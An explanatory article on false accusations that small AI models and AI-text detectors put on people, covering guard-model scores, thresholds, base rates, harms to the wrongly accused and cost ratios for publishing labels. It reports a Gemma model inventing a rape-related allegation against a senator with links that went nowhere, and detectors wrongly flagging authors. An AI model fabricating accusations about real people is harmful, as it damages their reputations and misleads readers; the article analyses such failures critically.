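# False accusations published by small AI models

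## What accusatory labels are and how small models produce them

An accusatory label is a statement that implies wrongdoing and is attached to a person, an organisation or an item of content. Examples are "suspected fraud" beside a seller's name and "AI-generated" under a picture whose maker tells customers that she draws by hand. Moderators can write such labels, but large websites have far more cases than people can read, so many leave the first judgement, and sometimes the only one, to an AI model, often a small one that is cheap enough to run on every case.

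The operator is whoever runs the system and decides to show its labels. The labelled person is the person or organisation that the label is about, or whose content carries it. A small model is a language model with fewer than about ten billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), or a smaller classifier trained for one task. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), a paper on how small models handle uncertainty, uses the same cutoff for language models.

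An online marketplace that uses a model to screen its sellers for fraud can handle the model's verdict in three ways. It can keep the verdict as an internal flag that only staff see and that prompts someone to review the account, send it to the seller as a notice, or publish it on the seller's page, where customers and competitors will read it. A wrong flag mostly wastes a reviewer's time, provided the reviewer checks the account before anyone suspends it. A wrong notice is worse, but the seller can answer it before anyone else hears of it. If the label is public, the seller can answer only after the damage has begun, and people who saw the label may never see the correction.

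Whether to publish is therefore a separate and harder decision than whether to screen. Evidence from flags and notices is still relevant, because a model makes the same mistakes whoever reads its output. People's reactions to a private accusation also give some indication of how they would react to a public one, though they probably understate it. But the level of error that is tolerable in screening does not carry over to publishing.

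### Four outcomes and the words for them

Here, a case is called guilty if the accusation is true and innocent if it is false, even where the "offence" is only having used a chatbot. Every case the system screens then ends in one of four ways.

| | The system labels the case | The system does not label the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilty** | True positive: a correct accusation | False negative: wrongdoing missed |
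| **Innocent** | False positive: a false accusation | True negative: rightly left alone |

A false positive is a case that the system labels although the accusation is untrue. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that get a label (bottom row), and the detection rate is the share of guilty cases that get one (top row). Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of labelled cases that are guilty (first column). People can easily mistake a low false-positive rate for high precision, which makes the system look better than it is. A customer looking at a labelled seller needs to know the precision, which can be poor even when the false-positive rate is low, if the base rate (the share of all screened cases that are guilty) is also low.

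The other terms describe the model's output. A score is the number the model gives a case. A higher score means wrongdoing is more likely by the model's estimate, but the score need not be a true probability. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 90 percent of the cases it scores at 90 percent turn out to be guilty. The threshold is the score above which the system labels a case. Abstention means giving no verdict because the evidence is too weak. The public can't tell an abstention from an acquittal, since neither puts a label on the page, but the operator can treat them differently, for instance by passing the undecided case to a person.

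### A score cut at a threshold

In most automated labelling, a classifier produces a score and the operator's software compares it with a threshold to decide whether to apply a ready-made label, so the model doesn't need to write an accusation. Language models can also produce the score, as in the guard models that companies use to screen chatbots' inputs and outputs. Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, is a convenient example because it has only three billion parameters and Mistral has published the code that produces the score.

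The operator gives the model three pieces of text. As the model card, Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, sets out, these are an instruction about context and strictness, a single yes/no question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the document to judge. A fixed message above them restricts the answer to "yes" or "no". The model reads everything in one pass and, like any language model, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An ordinary chatbot would pick a token and carry on writing. Here the software stops at the first token and looks up only two probabilities, the one for "yes" and the one for "no". It throws the rest away and rescales these two so that they add up to one:

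score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

With the default threshold of 0.5, the software flags the document whenever "yes" is more probable than "no", but an operator can change the threshold. Mistral's developer guide, *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, gives the borderline example of a request on a children's educational platform for a scary story about monsters that eat people. The request scores 0.531, so the software flags it at a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 but not at 0.7. The model's output is the same in each case, so whether the software makes an accusation depends on the threshold the operator chose.

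The operator also chooses the question, which matters at least as much. The same guide tests one insulting, menacing message with three questions, and the message scores 0.998 for harassment, 0.798 for threats and 0.007 for hate speech. All three answers are defensible, but a site that asked only about harassment and then published the label "hateful" would be making an accusation for which the model's score is close to zero.

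The software doesn't check whether the document can answer the question. A reader could tell from a listing whether it offers replica watches, but whether the seller is a fraudster usually depends on deliveries, refunds and intent, none of which the listing contains. The software would return a number between zero and one for both questions. The uses listed in the model card are screening users' prompts, screening a model's responses and detecting refusals, all of which happen inside a product. The operator adds the step of putting a verdict on a named person's page.

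A score of 0.9 means that the model rated "yes" nine times as probable as "no" as the next word, which is not the same as a nine-in-ten chance of guilt. Mistral's launch announcement, *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), calls the score "calibrated". The technical report, *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026), gives little support for that word in the sense an operator needs. It converts scores to verdicts at a cutoff of 0.5, then compares the model with its rivals by F1, which combines precision with the detection rate. This tests the verdicts, but the report doesn't test whether documents scored at 0.9 break the rule nine times in ten. The training data give another reason for caution. The team repeated examples with the answer "yes" to make up for a surplus of "no", which is ordinary practice, but it means that the mix the model learned from doesn't show how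 common fraud is among real sellers.

In the comparison of guard models by Calvi and colleagues, Google's ShieldGemma also outputs a score. Meta's LlamaGuard-4 and several others output only a label, so the operator has no threshold to adjust without extracting the token probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, at 20 billion parameters, writes out reasons before its label. The reasons are useful to a reviewer, but because they are free text, they can contain kinds of errors that a score cannot.

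### An accusation written as free text

A generative model can compose the accusation itself, for example when an operator asks it to summarise a seller's reputation or to explain in a sentence why the system flagged an account. The best-known failure of this kind involves Gemma, Google's family of open models, which anyone can download and run.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, described the exchange in a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 30 October 2025. Gemma was asked, "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" She has not, but Gemma answered that during her 1987 campaign for the state senate, a state trooper alleged that she had pressed him to obtain prescription drugs for her and that their relationship "involved non-consensual acts". Neither the trooper nor the accusation existed, and the campaign took place in 1998. Gemma also gave links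 to news articles as support, but they led to error pages and articles on other subjects.

Within days Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, but kept it available through its programming interface. In posts quoted in The Independent's *Google removes AI model after it accuses US Senator of sexual misconduct*, the company wrote that it "never intended this to be a consumer tool" and that smaller open models were known to make things up. Blackburn had alleged a bias against conservatives, and Google replied formally on 6 November. According to Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025), Google's vice-president Karan Bhatia called the outputs a technical problem common to large language models, and said anyone could reproduce them using the name of someone with different politics. Bhatia wrote that problems arise when consumers use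 smaller open models that are "not designed to be factual assistants", and when they enter a misleading premise.

Blackburn's second letter, of 19 November 2025, makes two objections unrelated to party. She argues first that Google's flagship model, Gemini, did not invent an allegation when given the same question, so the fault lay in Google's design and release choices and was not inherent in the technology. Her second objection is that removing Gemma from AI Studio did not contain the problem, because developers had already copied the model into hundreds of applications. This is clearly right about open models. Google's announcement of the next generation, *Gemma 4*, reports more than 400 million downloads and 100,000 variants. The Next Web (2026) reported that the larger versions of that generation were available in AI Studio by April 2026.

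The comparison with Gemini is harder to judge because it does not separate the effect of size from that of safeguards. Blackburn also did not specify which size of Gemma had answered, and the family includes models well above ten billion parameters. Research partly supports Google's explanation, in that small size raises the risk of hallucination but does not account for all of it. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, compared models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with larger commercial ones and found that the smaller group failed far more often to recognise the person or thing they were asked about. The larger models still got details wrong, and their advantage there was much narrower. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) also found that small models invented more information overall. Within the Gemma family, however, the larger of the two models tested invented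 significantly more than the smaller, though neither did so often.

The "misleading premise" claim is the weakest part of Google's reply, because Blackburn's example was an ordinary yes/no question with a true answer available. An operator would use the same form of question to ask whether a seller has been accused of fraud. An operator who publishes a small model's answer to that question is using the model in the way its maker warned against.

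The two ways of producing an accusation lead to different errors. When Shieldstral's score is wrong, the error concerns the one question the operator asked, and the operator can count such errors over many cases. Gemma supplied a crime, a witness and a year, along with links that made the story look checked. The text came with no single score for how likely the story was to be true, so the operator had nothing to apply a threshold to. *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, notes that the activist Robby Starbuck has already sued Google over text of this kind.

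### Why operators choose small models

Companies often choose small models for their speed. A video platform has to judge uploads as they arrive, and *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes the models that do this live as typically just a few hundred megabytes, because they must keep up with the flow of queries. The larger model in that system labels videos offline, and the small one learns from those labels. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026), on LinkedIn's labelling system, reports that a model of 0.6 billion parameters produced about 10,900 labels a second on one graphics processor. That was 2.3 times the output of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, although differences in set-up account for part of the gap. LinkedIn's labels accuse nobody, but a marketplace that rescreens every seller whenever a listing changes also needs a fast model.

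The cost of running a model depends on the hardware it needs. Google estimates that the largest Gemma 4 model needs about 70 gigabytes of memory at standard precision and the smallest about 11, while a compressed version of the smallest needs roughly one gigabyte and fits on a phone. Shieldstral runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes. Mistral offers no hosted version, so operators have to run it on their own machines or rented ones. This appeals to some operators. A marketplace that screens private messages or identity documents may not want to send them to another company, and in some settings it may not be allowed to.

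How much an operator loses by choosing a small model depends on the task. On familiar kinds of harmful text, the loss can be close to nothing. Shieldstral tied with GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a model nearly seven times its size, when scores were averaged over its English and multilingual text benchmarks. The larger model did somewhat better on rules that neither model had been trained on. Calvi and colleagues attribute this partly to its written reasoning, which also makes its answers much slower. A marketplace's own definition of "suspected fraud" is likely to be one of these unfamiliar rules. Shieldstral's F1 score was also markedly lower on users' prompts in Indonesian, and to a lesser degree in Arabic, than in English. F1 combines false accusations and missed violations, so the lower score doesn't show whether Indonesian speakers would face more false accusations or whether more of the guilty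 among them would go undetected.

Small models also tend to be overconfident. Reviewing earlier work, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal note that calibration generally improves with size. They also tested four models of two to eight billion parameters, adding "I don't know" to the options in multiple-choice questions. The models rarely chose it, and in several tests they never did. More often they switched from one wrong answer to another. An operator who wants a small model's answer withheld when the evidence is thin will have to build that check into the surrounding system.

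## Weighing the harm of a false accusation against the harm of silence

Lowering the threshold for publishing an accusation catches more wrongdoers but also accuses more innocent people, and raising it does the reverse. The right threshold depends on how harmful one false public accusation is compared with missing one wrongdoer. Testing the model can't settle that comparison, because it depends on what people lose in each case. The operator has to estimate it before using error rates to choose a threshold.

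### What the labelled person loses

A falsely accused person or business usually loses income first. A shopper who sees "suspected fraud" beside a seller's name can buy the same kettle from another seller, and so has no reason to take the risk, even if they half doubt the label. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says it lost contracts after Google's AI search summaries included a false claim that the state was suing it.

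Proving innocence also takes time. A 17-year-old in Maryland told NPR (2025) that teachers in two classes had accused her of using AI on three assignments. One accusation, from September, included a screenshot from a detector that put the probability of AI use at 30.76 percent, so by that figure she had more likely written the work herself. Her mother was still meeting teachers about the accusations in mid-November. The girl called the experience "mentally exhausting", though the accusations were private and concerned schoolwork.

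The best starting point for the effects on mental health is a systematic review, *Psychological impact of being wrongfully accused of criminal offences* (Brooks and Greenberg, 2020), which covers people wrongly accused of crimes that have a victim, such as abuse or murder. It found only 20 papers, with samples of one to 132 people. Many of the participants had spent years in prison, which a label on a website cannot cause, so much of the review transfers poorly. The most useful sample is a group of 30 British people, 12 of them teachers, who had been accused of abuse and were legally innocent. Some were never charged, and others were acquitted or won an appeal. Twenty-nine reported stigma or a damaged reputation, and 28 reported a significant financial burden. Twenty-three had depression, eight of them with suicidal thoughts, and 17 had probable post-traumatic stress disorder.

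A smaller study in the review looked at a situation closer to what an operator does. It followed ten care workers whose employers suspended them over an allegation and later cleared them. Six felt that others treated them as guilty both during and after the investigation, and six were still anxious after returning to work. Eight said the waiting and stress had made them doubt themselves.

These figures show what can happen to a wrongly accused person, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. Almost all the samples were small, the participants had chosen to take part, and none of the studies had a control group. Only one researcher did the screening and analysis for the review. Brooks and Greenberg also excluded accusations of scientific misconduct because such cases may not be comparable. That was sensible for their purpose, but research misconduct is probably the closest parallel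 to an "AI-generated" label on someone's writing, so the review is weaker evidence about authorship labels than about fraud labels. For a fraud label, it gives an operator reason to count harms beyond lost sales. An operator should not use its percentages for either label.

People tend to view exonerated prisoners much as they view real offenders, even when they know about the exoneration, and this seems likely to carry over to people falsely accused by AI models. Wrongly accused participants also found it harder to recover their old sense of themselves if nobody had apologised or publicly declared them innocent. An operator who counts only the days a false label is visible will therefore probably underestimate the damage, even if the correction comes quickly.

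### Accusations that nobody can settle

The people in those studies at least had a verdict in their favour. Accusations about authorship often end without one. Two publishing disputes in 2026 show the harm such an accusation does, though neither accusation has been proven false.

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette, one of the largest publishers in the United States, released it in Britain that autumn and planned an American edition for April 2026 through its imprint Orbit. Wall reports in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* that suspicion began on Reddit in mid-2025, when a user who claimed to be a book editor listed signs of machine writing: an adjective before nearly every noun, descriptions in threes, and an abundance of similes. The discussion spread to TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector,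 scored the book as 78 percent machine-written.

In March 2026 the New York Times took evidence of AI use in *Shy Girl* to Hachette, and the publisher dropped the book in both countries. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) reports that Hachette removed the book from its website shortly after the newspaper approached it. Hachette told Somers (2026), in *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated*, that Orbit had made its decision before the article appeared, which is compatible with the Publishers Weekly account.

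Ballard denies using AI and says that an acquaintance she hired to edit the self-published version used it. If she is right, the detector could have classified the text correctly, but the accusation that most readers took from the result, that Ballard had a machine write her novel, would be false. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* quotes her statement that "my name is ruined for something I didn't even personally do" and that her mental health was at "an all time low". The British edition had sold only about 1,800 copies, so most of her financial loss was the American launch and whatever would have followed it.

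Hachette said it had reviewed the text at length but never said how the book was written. Wall points out that readers will take the cancellation as proof of guilt, though it may reflect only doubt. Copyright in the United States requires a human author, so a publisher has a commercial reason to drop a book it cannot vouch for, and an accusation can do its full damage even if no one believes it.

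The second dispute concerns the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which is free to enter and drew 7,806 stories in 2026. On 18 May, two days after the regional winners were announced, the writer Nabeel Qureshi posted that "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, was written by ChatGPT. Another user ran the story through Pangram, which rated it 100 percent AI-generated. The company then tested every regional winner back to 2012 and reported in *AI is writing prize-winning fiction* (2026) that it had flagged three of the five regional winners of 2026 and the overall winner of 2025.

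Those percentages are easy to misread. Pangram cuts a text into segments, classifies each one, and reports the share that it classified as AI. A result of 100 percent means that it classified every segment as AI, but it may have been uncertain about any of them. If the 78 percent figure for *Shy Girl* is the same measure, it is the share of segments classified as AI, not the probability that a machine wrote the book.

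AI detectors gave conflicting results on Nazir's story. According to The Independent's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*, QuillBot's detector put the likelihood of machine authorship at zero. The newspaper ran the story through Pangram itself and again got an AI verdict, with a list of three smells ("damp earth, woodsmoke and the sour tang of fermenting cocoa") among the supposed signs. The literary magazine Granta, which had published the winning stories, asked the chatbot Claude, which answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", as Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports. In *Rausing Statement* (2026), Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, allowed that the AI critique might itself be biased and wrote that "perhaps we never will know" the truth.

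The same AI detector can give different results for the same text. Requarth, in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, quotes James Taranto of the Wall Street Journal, who rechecked three of the newspaper's opinion pieces after a research paper from Pangram had identified them as AI-generated. When he ran them through Pangram's website, it rated one as fully human and another as 44 percent AI. Only the third was again identified as AI-generated. Whatever the tool's average accuracy, the three writers' names were already attached to the accusation.

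The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, refused to use detectors. Its director-general, Razmi Farook, said in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) that the tools were fallible and that giving them unpublished stories raised problems of consent. Farook added that many finalists were at the start of their careers and had never faced international attention. The foundation spent a month interviewing all the regional winners and reviewing their drafts, notes and time-stamped files. On 22 June, in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026), Farook said the foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reports that Nazir won the overall prize eight days later.

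That review is the best available evidence, and it favours the writers. It isn't proof, because the foundation was judging its own prize and drafts can't rule out every use of a chatbot. For the person accused, the worst feature of an authorship accusation is that there is no bank record or delivery receipt to disprove it.

Evidence that satisfies one judge may also fail to satisfy the next. In November 2026 a British literary agent withdrew Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, over concerns about AI. According to a newsletter report that Kathleen Schmidt reposted, the agent wrote in a letter that Mertens had produced eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. Schmidt asked why Pangram had flagged the book when two other detectors had not. Mertens denies using AI, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*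 (2026). The doctoral student Jerry Falade offered time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages when his crime novel came under suspicion in July. His agents withdrew it anyway, and he lost a two-book deal reported at 2.4 million dollars. Falade's case is less clear, because the agents said that his account had changed in some respects. But as SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) notes, nobody involved had found that a machine wrote the book.

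NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that all the writers accused in that year's prize scandals were nonwhite, including Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, the winner of the Caine Prize, whom a review cleared. These cases are too few to show whether the tools or the people using them are biased, and prizes for Commonwealth or African writers will have many nonwhite winners anyway. An operator should still check whom its mistakes harm, because harm that repeatedly falls on the same group is worse than the same harm spread at random.

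### Companies that gain from an accusation

Pangram's list of suspect prize stories appears beneath an advertisement for its browser extension. Jeff Sneider, who wrote the newsletter report on *Wild Horse Country*, called the agent's letter "a hell of an advertisement" for the company's detector. This doesn't make the results wrong, and a firm that sells detection has a strong long-term interest in being right. But each public accusation brings Pangram immediate attention, while a mistake harms the writer first.

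In 2026, some websites were found to be flagging human writing as machine-written and then offering to "humanise" it for a fee. These sites gain customers from false positives, which an honest detector company would treat as faults in its product. A writer who pays also makes the accusation harder to disprove, because a machine has now altered the text. An operator who buys labels should find out what else the supplier sells, and to whom.

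### What the public and the operator lose

False labels also harm people who were never accused. Shoppers who avoid an honest seller may pay more elsewhere. *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (Tashfia, 2026) reports that, after the Commonwealth dispute, Granta ended a partnership of more than a decade. Future winners therefore lost a well-known place to appear in print. Wall adds that suspicion gives writers who might have been open about using AI a reason to hide it, which leaves readers knowing less than before.

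The operator mainly loses trust, and one experiment gives some idea of how much. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people work through 14 images with what they believed was an AI classifier. In half the conditions, participants played military operators looking for security risks. In the other half, they played social media moderators protecting children from harmful pictures. For most participants, the classifier raised one false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. A separate group of 117 people had rated beforehand which false alarms were severe. There were 16 conditions in all, including a control with no errors. After the last image, participants rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5.

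Average trust was 3.03 in the high-severity conditions and 3.27 in the low-severity ones. One participant wrote that the classifier "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one". Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe false alarm came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild one did. People seem to give extra weight to what they saw most recently, and a late error leaves the system no chance to regain trust.

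When Freel and colleagues compared individual conditions, though, they found significant differences only in the military setting. In the social media setting, which is closer to a marketplace, a severe last error lowered trust by about half a point compared with no error, a difference that could have been chance. With about 23 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The study supports the modest claim that one bad false accusation can outweigh a run of correct ones, at least where the stakes feel high.

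The participants could see that a flagged picture was harmless, but a marketplace's customers can't see that a labelled seller is honest. This difference matters more to an operator, because customers will go on trusting a bad system until a journalist or a court exposes it. Their steady trust is poor evidence that the labels are right. One exposed case can be enough to get a system withdrawn, as when Google pulled Gemma from its developer website after a single senator's complaint.

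### What silence costs

If nobody labels a fraudulent seller, the seller keeps taking orders. Each buyer may lose only a little, but the losses add up across buyers who can't warn one another, and an internal flag doesn't protect them while it waits for review. On a site where people hire babysitters or rent out rooms, a missed abuser may do harm that a refund can't repair. A timely warning would have helped these victims a great deal, and the operator's effort to be fair to someone else doesn't reduce the harm to them.

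The benefit of a warning is also easy to undercount. A wrongly labelled seller complains, hires a lawyer and perhaps talks to the press, but when a buyer reads a warning and walks away, there is no loss to record. An operator who weighs only documented harms will therefore lean towards silence.

However, the benefit of a public label is only the protection it adds beyond what the operator could do privately. A marketplace that holds each payment until the goods arrive can protect most buyers from a suspected fraudster without publishing an accusation. A label adds much more when the operator can't prevent the harm itself, for instance when a seller persuades customers to pay by bank transfer.

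The case for labelling authorship rests on honesty towards readers. Pangram co-founder Max Spero said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future*, "If you're not going to bother writing your newsletter, why should I read it?" Readers are entitled to care about that, and other writers have a stake too. The Commonwealth Prize pays its overall winner about 6,700 dollars, and if a machine had written the winning story, a person who wrote their own would have missed out on the prize.

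Some readers have clearly been deceived. *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) reports that in May 2026, readers of Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a nonfiction book about AI, discovered sources and quotations that appeared to be invented. Rosenbaum said that he had used ChatGPT and Claude in researching, writing and editing the book, and took full responsibility for the errors. Readers found the errors by checking the quotations, some of which were attributed to a living psychologist who could be asked about them. Such a check gives stronger evidence for an accusation than any style score, and it identifies what harmed readers.

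Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland about how many false alarms they would accept in return for safety. Each respondent read a short scenario in which software screens 200 passengers and officers examine the personal information of those it flags. The scenarios varied the number of false alarms from 1 to 30 and the number of real threats from 0 to 4. Respondents then chose whether to prioritize catching criminals, even with more false alarms, or protecting the privacy of innocent passengers. Someone who chose security after seeing ten false alarms would presumably accept more than ten, and someone who chose privacy would want fewer. The researchers used these choices to estimate how many false alarms people consider legitimate.

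People accepted false alarms for about 26 of the 200 passengers (12.9 percent) for air travel and 22 (11.1 percent) for sea travel. The paper's introduction gives a range of 9.7 percent, from men asked about ferries, to 14.7 percent, from women asked about flights. These figures are very high for a system that looks for terrorists and serious criminals. Surprisingly, whether the screening had caught four criminals or none made no detectable difference to the answers.

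Wernick and colleagues suggest that Finns' trust in their authorities may explain part of this, and they question how well people can take account of harms to others. Both points count against using the result to justify public labels. The scenario also assumed that the officers would clear every innocent passenger and that no neighbour or customer would ever hear of the check. If people are this relaxed about private suspicion of strangers, a marketplace's shoppers would probably accept far more false labels than its sellers would.

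### The cost ratio

The operator can sum up the comparison in one number, the cost ratio, which is the harm of one false public label divided by the harm of one missed wrongdoer. The running example here is 19 to 1, meaning that falsely labelling one honest seller is as bad as missing 19 fraudulent ones. If the harm of one miss is the unit, then:

total harm = 19 × (number of false labels) + (number of missed wrongdoers)

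Suppose the marketplace could label 100 more sellers, of whom 90 are guilty and 10 innocent. The labels would avoid 90 misses but add 10 false accusations. If one false accusation weighs as much as 19 misses, those 10 weigh as much as 190 misses, so the operator should label none of the sellers. The batch would break even at that ratio if 95 of the 100 were guilty. At a ratio of 5 to 1, the 10 false accusations would weigh only as much as 50 misses, and publishing the labels would be right, even though the model and its errors are the same.

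This calculation assumes that a correct label prevents all the harm of a miss. If half the shoppers ignore the warning, a correct label prevents only half of that harm, and the 100 labels would need to be even more accurate.

A ratio of 19 might come from the following invented figures. A false label costs an honest seller 9,000 dollars in profit before it comes down, plus 500 dollars' worth of time spent on the appeal. A fraudster whom the system misses takes 500 dollars from buyers before their complaints close the account. Dividing 9,500 by 500 gives 19. If a typical fraudster takes 5,000 dollars instead, the ratio is about 2 to 1. If the marketplace holds payments until delivery, so that a fraudster costs buyers only 100 dollars' worth of trouble, the ratio is 95 to 1. People could reason well and still reach any of these ratios, because they start from different guesses about the same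 website. None of these calculations includes the distress of sellers or buyers.

The ratio of the harm from a false label to the harm from a miss should also change with the accusation. For an "AI-generated" label on a novel, a miss leaves some readers with a false impression of a book they enjoyed, while a false label can end a career, so a ratio in the hundreds is defensible. For a warning about violence on a babysitter's profile, the ratio could fall below 1, because a miss may lead to a child being injured. A marketplace that applies one ratio to every label it publishes is almost certainly using the wrong ratio for some of them.

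Even perfect data would not settle some other disagreements. Many people think that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and an operator that publishes a false accusation does the harm itself, while one that stays silent only fails to prevent someone else's fraud. The English jurist William Blackstone also gave more weight to harming the innocent when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. The Finnish answers gave more weight to missed threats. Even with four real threats, the most in any scenario, 26 false alarms come to more than six innocent people for each threat, so a private check on an innocent passenger counted for less than a sixth as much as a missed criminal. Some people will reject this weighing altogether because they think sparing many buyers a small loss cannot make up for ruining one person's name. They would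 want a fixed limit on false labels, whatever the benefits.

An operator can act without resolving all this. It can choose a low and a high ratio that its critics on each side would accept, say 5 and 50. It should choose them before seeing how many labels the model would produce, because it will then be tempted to adjust the ratio to fit. If a batch of labels does more good than harm even at 50 to 1, the disagreement doesn't affect whether to publish it. If the batch does so only at 5 to 1, the case for publishing depends on a value judgement that the labelled sellers had no part in making.

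## How many published accusations will be false

If a false accusation does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, publishing a batch of accusations does more good than harm only if over 95 percent of them are correct. The operator can estimate this percentage, called the precision, before publishing anything, using the base rate, the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

Suppose the marketplace has 1,000,000 sellers and 0.5 percent of them are fraudulent, so there are 5,000 fraudsters and 995,000 honest sellers. Its model flags 90 percent of the fraudsters and 2 percent of the honest sellers. If the marketplace labels every flagged seller "suspected fraud", it publishes 4,500 correct labels and 19,900 false ones. More than four in five of the labels are therefore false (a precision of about 18 percent), even though the model flags only 2 percent of honest sellers.

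The same calculation works for any three rates. It is a form of Bayes' rule:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all sellers who are guilty and get a label. The denominator is that share plus the share of all sellers who are innocent and get a label.

Catching more fraudsters hardly improves precision, because the marketplace has 199 honest sellers for each fraudster. A model that caught every fraudster but flagged 2 percent of honest sellers would have a precision of only 20 percent. A model that caught 90 percent of fraudsters and flagged just 0.1 percent of honest sellers would produce 995 false labels and have a precision of about 82 percent.

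The base rate matters as much, and improving the model doesn't change it. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a hypothetical detector that catches 95 percent of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones. About 16 percent of its flags are correct if 1 percent of essays are machine-written, rising to 95 percent if half are. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar calculation for images and video. When 1 percent of items are synthetic, a detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of real items is correct in 48 percent of its flags.

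People are bad at this calculation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of mammograms, which detect 80 percent of breast cancers in women over 40 and wrongly flag 10 percent of healthy women. About 1 percent of the women have breast cancer, so only about 7 percent of those with a positive result have it. Physicians asked for that chance often give the detection rate of 80 percent instead. Shoppers who see a fraud label are unlikely to be better at judging how likely it is to be correct.

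### How good the model would have to be

Odds make it easier to work backwards from a target. The odds that a randomly chosen seller is a fraudster are 1 to 199. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

For the marketplace's model, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.02 = 45. The odds after a flag are therefore 45 to 199, a probability of 18 percent, as before.

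A precision of 95 percent means 19 correct labels for each false one. This is also the break-even point, where the harm from one false label equals the benefit from 19 correct ones. If the prior odds are 1 to 199, reaching 19 to 1 requires a likelihood ratio of 19 × 199, or about 3,780. A model that detects 90 percent of dishonest sellers could therefore wrongly flag at most about 1 in 4,200 honest ones.

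| False-positive rate | Correct labels | False labels | Precision | Harm of the false labels, in missed fraudsters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4,500 | 19,900 | 18% | 378,100 |
| 1% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% | 189,050 |
| 0.1% | 4,500 | 995 | 82% | 18,905 |
| 1 in 4,200 | 4,500 | 237 | 95% | about 4,500 |

At a cost ratio of 5 to 1, the limit would be about 1 in 1,100, and at 50 to 1, about 1 in 11,000. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is therefore slightly too high for even the most lenient of these limits.

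The table is also optimistic because it assumes that the detection rate stays at 90 percent. In practice, an operator lowers the false-positive rate by raising the threshold, so the model misses more fraudsters. If the stricter threshold caught only 30 percent of fraudsters, the model could wrongly flag no more than 1 honest seller in 12,600.

### The likelihood ratio wall

Some evidence, such as a DNA match, leaves little doubt even if the suspect is one person among a million. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) puts the chance that an innocent person matches a standard DNA profile at about one in a trillion.

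Fraud models usually add up many weak cues instead. Pollanen's example is a system that checks people against 1,000 attributes and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching each attribute, so about 1 innocent person in 4,400 would be flagged by chance. In a city of a million, that means 226 false alerts, far too many to be useful for finding a handful of terrorists. The system would be about good enough for a marketplace with 5,000 fraudsters, provided that nine in ten of them matched at least 15 attributes.

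But the simple calculation assumes that the cues are independent, and on a marketplace they rarely are. An honest new seller has no reviews, no sales history and a recently opened bank account, all because they have just started selling. Pollanen roughly calculates that a year of daily observations can provide only as much evidence as about six independent ones if each day's behaviour resembles that of the surrounding month. A model that treats related cues as independent will flag far more innocent people than the simple calculation suggests.

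Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, argues that for some rare events the available evidence can't support a confident accusation. The paper examines software that American courts use to predict which defendants will commit violence if released before trial. In most places, police re-arrest 2 to 5 percent of released defendants for a violent felony. At 3 percent, a "high risk" flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right even half the time, and Pollanen estimates that current tools reach 2 to 6. In a public dataset from Broward County, Florida, a tool called COMPAS had a ratio of 4.3. At a base rate of 3 percent, about 12 percent of its flags would be correct.

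Rescaling the scores to match observed frequencies doesn't help, because the defendants stay in the same order and the same people end up above the equivalent threshold. Moving the threshold does change the ratio, so "wall" is slightly too strong a word. Pollanen answers that tools this weak would need a threshold so high that they would flag very few people and miss most of the violent ones.

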